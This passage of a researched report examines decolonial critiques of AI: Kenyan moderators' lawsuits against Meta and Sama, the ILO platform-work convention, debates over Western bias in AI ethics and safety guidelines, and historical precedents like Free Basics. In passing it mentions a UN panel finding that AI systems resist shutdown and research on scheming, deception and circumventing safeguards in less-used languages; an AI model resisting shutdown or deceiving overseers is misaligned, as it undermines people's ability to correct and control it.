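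A larger case followed in March 2023, after Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. The moderators alleged that the dismissals were retaliation for organising and that Majorel had told its recruiters to avoid them. Foxglove (2023), which supported the moderators, reported that in June a judge issued an interim order requiring Meta and Sama to keep them in their jobs and pay them until a full hearing. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators* quotes the ruling's description of Meta as "the owner of the digital workplace". That reasoning challenges the central feature of the outsourcing model, because it bases responsibility on who controls the work rather than on who is named in the contract.

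The moderators gained less from the order than its wording suggested. They asked the court to punish Meta for not paying them, but another judge ruled in December 2023 that the company was not in contempt (JURIST, *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta*, 2023). In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

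The two cases now run together. In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta executive and several other witnesses for cross-examination but had not yet set a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The claims of forced labour and trafficking therefore remain allegations, four years after Motaung filed them. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that in November the Oversight Lab, an African technology policy group, was still calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

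Moderators also organised outside court. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. Its leaders later co-wrote the study with Pidoux, which reports that the workers want better conditions and want employers to recognise data work as skilled, but do not object to the work itself.

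Data workers in Kenya cannot assume that their government will support them. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively backed Meta. Yet the same industry has also exposed Meta to Kenyan courts. In a separate case over hate speech in Ethiopia, which Gathimba describes, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their claim.

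### A treaty on platform work

Labour demands have already led to a binding text inside the UN system, through a body that has little to do with AI diplomacy. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which employers and workers vote alongside governments. Its 2025 conference decided to draft a convention and a recommendation on platform work, and the next conference adopted the convention, No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to eight, with 36 abstentions.

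Human Rights Watch (2026) calls the ILO's Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The Convention covers pay, safety and health, social security, algorithmic management, and whether workers are classified as employees or self-employed. Data workers who are misclassified as self-employed may have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. Eurofound says the Convention applies to platform workers whatever their legal status, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* reports that it covers data work.

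The Convention therefore seems clearly to cover a student in Cairo who labels images through Appen. It is less clear whether it covers a salaried moderator in a Nairobi office. The Convention applies to "all digital labour platforms", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026), and an outsourcing firm with supervisors and desks is not obviously a platform. Most of the people Pidoux and colleagues surveyed worked for such firms, and they may gain more from the Kenyan courts than from the ILO.

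The Convention will also bind only the states that ratify it. A government that competes for outsourcing contracts might hesitate to ratify it if it expects clients to move to a cheaper country. That risk is one reason to set a standard internationally.

The Convention covers ordinary subjects of labour law, and a delegate could vote for it without believing that the AI industry is colonial. Civil-society groups brought labour demands into the UN's AI debate in a July 2026 statement, after the ILO had adopted the Convention. The Convention is therefore good evidence that workers' complaints can shape UN rules, but it does little to show that decolonial scholarship did so.

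### Is data labour extractive?

The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, has done much to popularise the comparison between AI companies and empires. In an interview with the AI Now Institute for a series that preceded the 2026 New Delhi summit, she argued that Silicon Valley develops AI much as old empires operated, with companies taking land, minerals, data and labour while the people who supply them receive little of the value. She sympathises with governments that offer cheap labour to gain a place in the supply chain, but thinks they give up more power by doing so.

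"Extractive" is a narrower word than "colonial". It means taking labour from a place while the value goes elsewhere. Much of the evidence fits this definition. The clients are mostly in rich countries, workers earn below the national average, and Meta could withdraw from a contract that supported more than a thousand jobs. But nobody has shown how much of an AI company's revenue depends on a particular labeller in Nairobi, or what share of it stays in Kenya as wages, rent and tax.

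Comparing pay with the average wage also does not show that people are worse off for taking the work, because neither survey measured what they would otherwise earn. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67 percent among Kenyans aged 15 to 34 and acknowledge that data work provides income where formal jobs are scarce. They add that this scarcity leaves workers with little bargaining power, which lets employers offer low wages and precarious contracts.

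Data work can leave workers better off than they would be without it and still exploit them. Philosophers call this mutually advantageous exploitation, in which the weaker party gains from a deal that takes unfair advantage of their lack of alternatives. This description fits the evidence better than pure loss does, and it explains why workers can protest against both Sama's conditions and losing their jobs there. A boycott could leave them with nothing, while higher pay, longer contracts and counselling would address their complaints. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when clients insist on it.

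Not all data work follows this pattern. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) examined Tattle, an organisation that builds safety datasets with people with relevant experience, and most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with their pay. But they included academics, journalists and psychologists who took part mainly because they supported the project's goals. Their satisfaction shows that data work need not be exploitative, but it is weak evidence about people who depend on such work for their income.

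The work is also changing as AI developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers that a general annotator could not judge, and use AI models to produce or label data that people once prepared. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 model were synthetic. If routine labelling declines, the main grievance in places like Nairobi may become the loss of poorly paid work. Specialist rating could pay much better, but a degree may not be enough to get that work. All the union officers who worked with Pidoux had degrees, yet the industry had treated their jobs as unskilled.

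### What would make it colonial?

Low pay and insecure contracts are evidence of exploitation wherever they occur. Telus, a Canadian contractor, cut 2,062 jobs at its Barcelona operation in 2025 after Meta ended a moderation contract there. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union is suing both companies over the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. The dispute closely resembles the Kenyan one but took place in a former imperial power, so the outsourcing model can evidently operate outside former colonies.

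Still, more than half of the Barcelona workers had begun legal action alleging pay discrimination based on language and origin. If they are right, a hierarchy of peoples may operate inside a European office too. That would be closer to Quijano's idea of coloniality than to a simple contrast between rich and poor countries.

Colonial history influences where some of the work goes. Pidoux and colleagues cite French companies' use of contractors in Madagascar, a former French colony, as an example of outsourcing along old imperial ties. A shared language and low wages could also explain this choice, although French is widely used in Madagascar because France ruled it. In Venezuela, by contrast, the immediate reason people accepted such low pay was a recent crisis. Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that data-labelling companies had found a large, cheap workforce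 there during the country's economic collapse.

Control over how data is labelled may be better evidence of coloniality than low wages. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, describes annotators in the Global South who set aside their own cultural understanding and guess what the client wants, because they fear that they won't be paid for a "wrong" answer. For example, a Kenyan rater may know that a phrase is harmless in Nairobi but mark it offensive because the instructions reflect American usage. The model then learns the client's standard and applies it to users in Kenya as if it were neutral. Low pay alone does not explain why the client's standard prevails, but the theory of coloniality offers a possible explanation.

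Even this evidence may reflect clients' power over workers in general rather than a colonial relationship, since a client can also impose its view on workers in Ohio. Surveys of Kenyan workers alone are not enough to separate these explanations. Researchers could give annotators in several countries the same task, pay and instructions, and then check whose disagreements the client accepts. They could also compare former colonies with equally poor countries that no empire ruled.

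## Why do decolonial scholars call AI ethics and safety Western?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety tend to present their principles as universal, but decolonial scholars argue that these principles are Western. The criticism covers both ethics research, which deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and accountability, and safety research, which deals mainly with misuse and loss of control. A similar problem arises in data labelling when a Kenyan annotator marks a harmless phrase as offensive because an American client would.

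Scholars who call AI ethics and safety "Western" may be making any of three accusations: that people in rich countries wrote the guidelines, that the writers took values such as individual autonomy for granted, or that researchers measure some harms and overlook others. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, officials in Brussels might write a rule that suits Ghana better than one that officials in Accra have copied.

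### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

In 2020 Mohamed and colleagues sorted harms from AI into three kinds and linked each to colonial history. Two of the three authors worked at DeepMind, so the critique came partly from inside the industry.

They use "algorithmic oppression" to mean automated systems that keep one social group subordinate to another. Their examples include predictive policing in New Delhi, facial recognition cameras on Singapore's lampposts, Kenya's biometric identity scheme, and hate-speech filters that label Black and queer ways of speaking as toxic. An American health algorithm shows that this can happen unintentionally. It used patients' medical costs to decide who needed extra care, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones because the US health system had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill.

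Mohamed and colleagues argue that researchers usually discuss such cases one at a time and without historical context, so they miss the racism and class inequality that connect them. That history may well explain which groups are most disadvantaged, but it is less useful for explaining why Singapore's independent government puts cameras on its own streets.

"Algorithmic exploitation" covers industries that take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. The paper's two cases are data labour and beta-testing, which means trying out early versions of software on real users. Some organisations test abroad because the law at home would forbid it or because the other country has few safeguards, a practice known as "ethics dumping". Mohamed and colleagues compare this with the British Empire's use of its colonies as laboratories for medicine and science.

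Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They report that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and that it planned to use them later in American and British elections. The Nigerian case fits this sequence better than the Kenyan one, because Kenyans voted nine months after the 2016 US election, in which the company had worked for Donald Trump's campaign. They also ask why the company's conduct became an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies, a question that does not depend on the order of events.

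The other two examples of testing come from rich countries, and they show that exploitation in this sense occurs along racial lines as well as between countries. New Zealand's government first aimed a predictive system for child welfare at Māori families. The data company Palantir worked with police in New Orleans on software that singled out individuals and neighbourhoods for surveillance. The public had not approved the software, and it disproportionately affected Black residents.

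"Algorithmic dispossession" occurs when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them. Mohamed and colleagues apply the term to international AI guidelines, which rich countries dominate, and to "AI for Good" projects, in which outsiders bring technology to poor communities without giving them much say. They quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries would have to become economic dependants of China or the United States, whichever supplied most of their AI software. The term fits Lee's scenario better than the guidelines, because a country excluded from drafting them has not obviously lost something it used to have.

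### What the tactics would change

Mohamed and colleagues call their three remedies tactics because they do not expect any of them to settle the matter. The first, questioning technical assumptions during the work itself, comes from the computer scientist Philip Agre, who called it "critical technical practice". For instance, safety researchers say there is a specification problem when a system does something other than what its designers wanted. A critical engineer would also ask who chose those goals. Mohamed and colleagues call for "social safety" alongside technical safety, though they leave the term largely undefined. They also suggest that AI can help expose injustice, and cite a study that used machine learning to look for racial and economic disparities in psychiatric care.

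Mohamed and colleagues cite model cards, short documents that describe what an AI system does and where it fails, as an example of "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the margins. In one case, people affected by a toxicity-scoring system exposed its limitations, and its developers recorded improvements in later releases. Citizens' juries and joint design with local communities serve the same purpose.

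The remaining tactic is to build political communities that can contest a system and have it reversed. The paper names grassroots groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, and recommends that technologists replace benevolence with solidarity.

A company could fully adopt the first two tactics without giving up any control over data, computing power or release decisions. The call for political communities would shift more power but is the vaguest proposal. Mohamed and colleagues recognised the danger and warned of "predatory inclusion", in which marginalised people are included on terms that harm them.

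### A seat at the table

Png, the third author, took up that problem two years later. UNESCO, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the UN Secretary-General's technology office had begun to bring more Southern voices into their AI work. Png calls this approach "inclusive AI governance" and partly credits Southern advocates inside those forums for its popularity. But she finds that its organisers rarely examine the history or the institutions that caused the exclusion.

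According to Png, Southern critics are at least as interested in what a meeting can change as in who attends it. They ask who owns the cables and patents, who mines the minerals in the hardware, and who labels the data. Png cites research on the points where internet providers connect to the networks that deliver large companies' content. Most of these points are in the Global North, and more than twice as many Southern as Northern countries have none, so Southern providers pay more for access. An African delegate's participation in an ethics panel would not by itself lower those costs.

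Png calls this the "paradox of participation", a development studies term for cases where representation improves while structural harm continues. She also borrows *gatopardismo* from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, who uses it for people who advocate revolutionary change but alter existing power only on the surface.

The charge of colonialism becomes impossible to refute if exclusion counts as colonial and inclusion counts as a disguise for it. Png avoids this problem by defining success as Southern participants gaining a share of agenda-setting, decisions and resources. By that standard, the UN's Scientific Panel does well on seats, since one of its two co-chairs must come from a developing country. It does much less about resources, because it writes reports and cannot build data centres or waive patents.

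Png proposes three roles for Southern governments, campaigners, companies and academics. The first is to challenge rules that exclude them, for example through lawsuits and campaigns to suspend facial recognition. The second is to serve as recognised experts on which harms matter, because people who live with a system often know best how it fails. The third is to supply other ways of governing. Her examples include programmes in Brazil, Mexico and India that give citizens direct access to state institutions, alliances of governments such as the G77, and data that local communities collect and own.

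These roles can conflict, as Png acknowledges. A government may speak for the Global South at the United Nations while its citizens sue it over surveillance.

### Who wrote the guidelines?

The accusation about authorship is the easiest of the three to check. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI from governments, companies and other organisations. Twenty came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom and 19 from the European Union and its other member states. India and the United Arab Emirates had one each. No African or South American country had issued any, although some may have contributed to documents from international bodies.

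*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a newer and larger count, found much the same. The study, done mostly by researchers based in Brazil and revised until 2024, reviewed 200 guidelines. North America produced 34.5 percent of them and Western Europe 31.5 percent, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5 percent.

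Language and public access probably explain some of the gap. The 2019 list contains nothing from China, which already had a large AI industry, so it may partly reflect which documents researchers in Zurich could find and read. Counting documents is also a crude way to measure influence, because it would rank Finland, which has three entries, one of them from a bank, above China.

Many governments in the Global South now have their own AI strategies or institutions. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, lists 14 African countries with national AI strategies and at least ten Southeast Asian countries with a national policy or strategy. India opened an AI safety institute in January 2025. According to Brookings' *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way*, Southeast Asian governments have their own approach, which favours open-source AI and multilingual models.

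Locally written policies do not always reflect local thinking, however. Mohamed and colleagues worried that governments would copy guidelines that did not fit their needs. At a webinar on Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel, who studies Latin American policy, described the safety requirements in most of the region's bills as generic and inconsistent. Brazil's bill, which came out of three years of discussion with the groups concerned, was the exception.

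Png herself offers the best argument against seeing the South as powerless. She cites historians of the UN who call it a "convenient narrative" that Southern countries had little effect on universal norms, and who show that these countries often blocked proposals or introduced new ones. Mohamed and colleagues describe a case that supports her, in which India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit, because they felt it ignored their priorities. The paper presents this as evidence of exclusion, but it equally shows that large developing countries can refuse such agreements.

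Authorship is probably the most convenient of the three complaints for a government to raise at the UN, because the obvious remedy is a seat that the government itself would fill.

### Whose values do the guidelines assume?

Many Western ethical theories start from an individual who makes choices and holds rights against others, whereas relational theories start from the ties between people. The best-known relational theory in this debate is ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. Mohamed and colleagues mention it only in passing, as a resource for building political community. Png cites Sabelo Mhlambi's fuller 2020 proposal to use ubuntu as an ethical and human rights framework for governing AI.

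The difference matters most when individual consent conflicts with the interests of a group. Suppose a company pays villagers to record traditional stories to train a speech model, and each speaker signs a consent form and receives a fair fee. Someone who looks only at individual autonomy may see nothing wrong, but someone with a relational view would ask whether the stories belonged to any one speaker and whether the village had agreed. The Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which Png discusses, claims collective as well as individual rights over data for similar reasons.

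Some scholars question the idea of data itself. In *Making relations*, Lythberg, Wolfgramm and colleagues (2025) draw on the crafts and embodied knowledge of Moana Oceania, the Pacific peoples' own name for their region. They dispute the idea that data is a raw material from which anyone can legitimately make knowledge. If they are right, a better consent form would not solve the villagers' problem, because the mistake was to treat the stories as material in the first place.

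The guidelines only partly support this accusation. Jobin and colleagues found freedom or autonomy in 34 of the 84 documents they reviewed, so it was hardly the dominant principle. But solidarity, the principle closest to a relational ethic, appeared in only six, where it mostly concerned jobs and the social safety net.

Defenders of universal principles can point to a good deal of agreement. More than half of the 84 documents called for transparency, fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* identified 17 principles that recur across the 200 documents it reviewed. People can also support the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Kantian and a believer in ubuntu may both vote to ban secret surveillance, the first because it violates the person watched and the second because it damages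 trust among neighbours.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because wealthy countries produced most of the documents in both samples. The same principle also sometimes meant different things in different documents. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents treated fairness as removing unwanted bias from a system, while others treated it as a right to appeal against the system's decisions. Companies referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or unwanted bias. Some demands also conflict in practice. Reducing bias requires larger and more varied datasets, but people who want control over their information may refuse to supply the data.

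A Kenyan court case gives a better reason to doubt a sharp divide between Western and non-Western values. When the government introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court, relying on the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination in Kenya's own constitution. They did not treat individual rights as foreign, and if the state had dismissed those rights as Western, it would have taken away their best defence.

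History can still change what people need a right to protect them from. Png notes that the government's smart identity card reminds some South Africans of the population register the apartheid state used to classify people by race. A privacy expert who thinks mainly about advertisers might miss that fear. The argument about values is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of how experts interpret shared principles than as a claim that Africans or Pacific Islanders hold different principles.

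### Which harms count as safety?

The third accusation bears most directly on the AI risk agenda. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a series on what AI safety means to the "Global Majority", roughly the Global South. Okolo, who edited the series, accepts that safety research traditionally covers immediate risks such as bias as well as existential ones. But she objects that the dominant discussion favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised people already face. Her description of those scenarios is already out of date, given the Scientific Panel's finding about systems that resist shutdown.

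Okolo's most concrete evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. She argues that widely used ones such as MMLU and TruthfulQA rely heavily on English and on knowledge of the United States. She would add tests such as the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national secondary exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and a poor score on Brazilian history does not in itself endanger anyone. Her argument bears on safety when a model gives a Thai patient worse medical advice than an American patient, or when a safeguard that works in English fails in Thai.

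*Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* (Ramlal, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. Caribbean Creole languages often lack standard spelling and large digital collections of text, so AI systems may misread them and safety mechanisms may fail. Collecting more data would help, but Ramlal also fears that foreign companies would control the data and sell products made from it without benefiting the people who supplied it.

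Other contributors wanted a much wider definition. Ramlal would include economic resilience and the emigration of skilled workers, because chatbots could replace staff in the region's call centres. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, told the Brookings audience that the safety movement had failed and become a "technological theology" that ignored present harm. In *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025), he objects to data centres' energy and water use and proposes basing policy instead on Māori and Aboriginal ideas of responsibility for the land.

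Rising seas and lost jobs may well matter more to a Pacific or Caribbean government than a model's resistance to shutdown. But a company can test before release whether its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and it has no comparable test for brain drain. If "safety" covers every way that AI might affect a society, engineers can no longer tell from the word what to check. Climate, labour and trade policy already deal with many of these harms and have stronger tools for them. A narrow definition, however, could exclude those harms from the budgets and summits now devoted to "safety".

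Levy Daniel told the same audience that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety". Ordinary Spanish uses *seguridad* for both safety and security, so a Latin American official may reasonably think an AI safety proposal is about policing or cyberdefence.

### Race in safety research

Until recently this accusation rested mostly on examples. Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure it in *Whose Safety?*. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers and record which harms each abstract mentioned. A second model repeated the task on samples, and one of the researchers reviewed the cases where the two models' results differed.

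Silva and Oduro took their hypothesis from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argues that Western thought took one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to represent humanity, and defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human. They reasoned that safety researchers who had inherited this view would treat harm to "humanity" as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. They also stated in advance which results would count against their hypothesis.

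| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Total, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |
| Draws on data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |

These differences are partly due to the definitions used. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They classified most studies of social bias in language models as ethics, so the safety category was bound to contain little about race. They acknowledge this and say that their argument does not rest on it. The 11 percent figure has a similar weakness, because an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm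 to people. A paper on stopping a model from helping to spread a lethal disease could therefore be counted as not mentioning such harm.

The model also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, separately from the paper's category. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others showed that safety measures such as toxicity filters, attempts to make models less offensive, and alignment training had harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A safeguard that wrongly silences one group of users has failed as a safeguard, so safety researchers have reason to study these failures whatever they think of Wynter.

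Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that harm is classed as catastrophe or bias according to who suffers it rather than how severe it is. Their data cannot establish this because they did not measure severity. Safety researchers could answer that they divide the work by cause, and that an engineered pandemic would kill people in Salvador as readily as in San Francisco. The study also found little sign of the supposed obsession with catastrophe in the published papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with biological risk, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or methods of controlling untrustworthy models. Most papers concerned how models work internally, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. The sample left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where more of the work on catastrophic risk may appear.

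Even among ethics abstracts, fewer than 2 percent named Black communities, and only 42 of 4,226 papers took the Global South or decolonial perspectives as their main subject. Ethics research nearly quadrupled over the period, so the growth of safety research did not shrink it. If these fields are Western in what they study, the problem is older than the boom in safety research and also affects ethics research, the critics' own side.

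Some Southern researchers would rather extend the existing safety agenda than replace it. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon also object that the region is left out of important discussions. But Kraprayoon told the Brookings webinar that one standard safety concern, AI that helps criminals carry out cyberattacks, is already a Southeast Asian problem. Hundreds of thousands of people work in scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, and cloned voices and automated phishing could make the centres more effective. He wants testers to draw on local knowledge of how these networks operate, and to check whether users can get round a model's safeguards in less widely used languages. Rich countries also have reason to pay for this work since, by his account, the centres already cost Americans billions of dollars a year.

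## Which of these arguments are older than the scholarship?

Developing countries were asking for technology, a say in international rules and control over their own industrial policy decades before Thatcher and colleagues wrote about data colonialism in 2016. Diplomats first made these demands about factories, medicines and news agencies. A government that now makes them about AI may be drawing on decolonial theory, but it could equally be repeating its own earlier positions.

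### Centre and periphery

In 1950 the United Nations published an English edition of *The Economic Development of Latin America and Its Principal Problems*, by the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch. He divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that supplied it with food and raw materials. When factories in the centre became more productive, he argued, their owners and workers kept much of the gain as higher profits and wages. In the periphery, competition passed the gain from more productive mines and plantations on to foreign buyers as lower prices. A coffee exporter would therefore have to sell more and more coffee to buy the same tractor. Economists still disagree about how far commodity prices have followed this pattern, but Prebisch's remedy, industrialisation, shaped policy across Latin America.

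Dependency theorists such as Andre Gunder Frank went further in the 1960s and argued that the growth of rich countries kept others poor. Quijano worked in this tradition, for a time at the UN's economic commission in Santiago, before he developed the concept of coloniality. An article on decolonial AI and a speech by a Latin American minister can sound alike, even if neither influenced the other, because their arguments come from the same economics.

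Prebisch also took the argument into diplomacy. In 1964 he became the first head of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), and developing countries founded the G77 at the end of its first conference.

### The new orders of the 1970s

In May 1974, at a special session that Algeria requested, the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order without a vote. In it, governments named "neo-colonialism in all its forms" among the greatest obstacles to development. They claimed full sovereignty over natural resources, equal participation in solving the world's economic problems, and access to modern science and technology. Several rich countries stated reservations afterwards, but the reference to neo-colonialism remained part of an agreed UN text. Half a century later, the Assembly left such language out of its resolution on the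 AI panel.

A parallel campaign called for a New World Information and Communication Order. A few Western agencies, including Reuters and the Associated Press, supplied most international news, so a newspaper in Lagos might learn about Nairobi from a London editor. The campaign's advocates wanted news to flow in both directions, and they objected to foreign control of the equipment. The historian Quinn Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter that the industrial North then dominated infrastructure including telephone wires and submarine cables. Kwet's argument about who owns the cables is thus at least forty years old.

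*Many Voices, One World*, the 1980 report of a UNESCO commission led by the Irish statesman Seán MacBride, supported stronger communications systems in developing countries and a better balance in the flow of news. Western governments and press organisations feared that the proposed new information order would give states an excuse to control journalists. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain followed a year later. The fear had some basis, since several governments that supported the order censored their own newspapers. Claims to data sovereignty raise the same difficulty, because a state can use them against foreign companies or against its own citizens.

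Governments also argued about satellite data. From 1972, American Landsat satellites photographed the whole planet, and a foreign company could search images of a country for signs of minerals even if that country's own geologists had never seen the images. Argentina and Brazil proposed requiring a state's consent before others released information about its natural resources. The UN principles on remote sensing, which the General Assembly adopted in 1986, do not include this veto, but they entitle a country to obtain the images of its territory on reasonable terms. The phrase "data sovereignty" hardly existed before 2011, according to UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021*, but the claim behind it is much older.

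The scholarship took some of its vocabulary from these quarrels. Thomas McPhail's 1981 book *Electronic Colonialism* grew out of the dispute at UNESCO. In their review, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo trace the idea from McPhail to Melinda Robins, who asked in a 2002 study of Senegal whether the internet would change colonial inequalities or reproduce them. Other scholars had dated "digital colonialism" to a 2013 book by Roberto Casati, who used it as a metaphor for the belief that any activity that can go digital must do so. The two reviewers found that few scholars have followed Casati's usage, since up to 92 percent of the studies they examined relied on history or on a North–South framework.

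### Patents, plants and the climate

The quarrel over patents goes back to at least 1961, when Brazil persuaded the General Assembly to request a study of how patents affected the transfer of technology to poorer countries. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, governments negotiated an UNCTAD code of conduct on technology transfer but never agreed on a text. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, instead requires most members to protect patents for at least 20 years. It also obliges rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed ones. Campaigns for cheaper HIV drugs then led trade ministers to declare in 2001 that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

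Disputes over plants and traditional knowledge are a closer precedent for data, because a company can copy knowledge, like data, without depriving anyone of it. In 1995 the US patent office granted a patent on the use of turmeric to heal wounds. An Indian research council showed that Indians had long used it that way, and the office cancelled the patent in 1997. The complaint was that somebody had taken knowledge from India without paying and claimed it as property. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity had already recognised states' sovereign rights over genetic resources and called for a fair sharing of the benefits. A government that wants a share of the profits from its citizens' data could cite that treaty without mentioning colonialism.

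The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities comes from climate diplomacy. Under Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, developed countries should carry more of the burden because of the pressure their societies place on the environment and the technology and money they have. The climate convention signed at the same summit applied the principle to greenhouse gases and said that developed countries should take the lead. The United States stated at Rio that it did not accept that Principle 7 created any obligation or liability.

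The two reasons do not apply equally well to AI. Rich countries plainly have more money and computing power, but their contribution to the harm is harder to measure because AI has no agreed equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. The principle also starts from a common danger, so a government that invokes it over AI safety is arguing about who should pay for protection and need not deny the risk.

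### Free Basics

Activists writing about the internet combined these complaints before most of the scholarship appeared. Knowledge Commons Brasil's *Digital Colonialism & the Internet as a Tool of Cultural Hegemony*, an activist text from about 2014, attacks TRIPS for keeping valuable knowledge in the North. It repeats the argument about news, citing Hurricane Sandy, which struck Haiti, Jamaica and Cuba in 2012 while online coverage concentrated on New York. It also objects that companies harvest people's data without paying them, and it puts the advertising value of a Facebook user at $4.84 a year. Activists were treating data as something taken from the South at least two years before Thatcher and colleagues published their article.

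The same text uses a 2012 UNCTAD report's figure that Nigeria imported 90 percent of its software, so in this case the activists took their evidence from the UN.

Free Basics gave campaigners a specific product to oppose. Facebook launched the service in India in 2015 under the name Internet.org. Its partner, a mobile operator, waived data charges for selected websites, a practice called zero-rating. Facebook presented the service as a first step online for people who could not afford a connection. Opponents relied mainly on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike, and in February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different content.

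The ban therefore rested on a pricing rule, but most of the publicity was soon about colonialism. Marc Andreessen, a Facebook board member, responded on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India. He deleted the remark and apologised, but it gave the critics their best example of the attitude they were objecting to.

Free Basics met less resistance elsewhere. Nothias (2019), in *Access granted*, found that it had spread to some 32 African countries without much public scrutiny. He had to check its availability himself, using a virtual private network over several months. In an interview for NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, he also cited a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents, which showed that technical faults had led to charges for some users of Facebook's "free" services. Together, these users paid about $7.8 million a month in the year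 from July 2020.

Critics of Free Basics made an old complaint and a newer one. In 2017 Ellery Biddle, advocacy director of the citizen-media network Global Voices, called it digital colonialism, saying it turned users into passive consumers of "mostly western corporate content". MacBride's commission would have recognised that objection. An activist told the Internet Health Report in 2018 that a cut-down internet for the poor was like a subsistence diet. The newer complaint, which UNCTAD repeated in 2021, was that such schemes collect data on poor people's behaviour and help large companies expand. But a ban could also keep people with no other affordable access offline, at least for a time.

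### "Data colonisation" in India

Indian business leaders took up the language next. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, recalled Gandhi's struggle against political colonisation and called for a new movement against "data colonisation". He said Indians should own and control India's data. The following month the government published a draft e-commerce policy titled "India's Data for India's Development", which proposed keeping much more data inside the country.

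Couldry and Mejias had published their article on data colonialism a few months before Ambani spoke, so it could have influenced him. But he hardly needed their article to know about Gandhi. Couldry and Mejias object to companies turning people's lives into a resource, whereas Ambani objected to foreign companies doing so. He also owned Jio, a mobile network that stood to gain from limits on foreign rivals. In 2020 Facebook paid $5.7 billion for nearly 10 percent of Jio's parent company.

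The government had motives besides commerce. UNCTAD describes India's approach as an attempt to keep rich countries from profiting at India's expense, but also notes that regulators wanted local copies of data to enforce Indian law. Civil society groups objected that a draft data protection bill let the government exempt any of its own agencies, which could have left Indians exposed to the state even if the bill protected them from Facebook.

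### Raw data and digital intelligence

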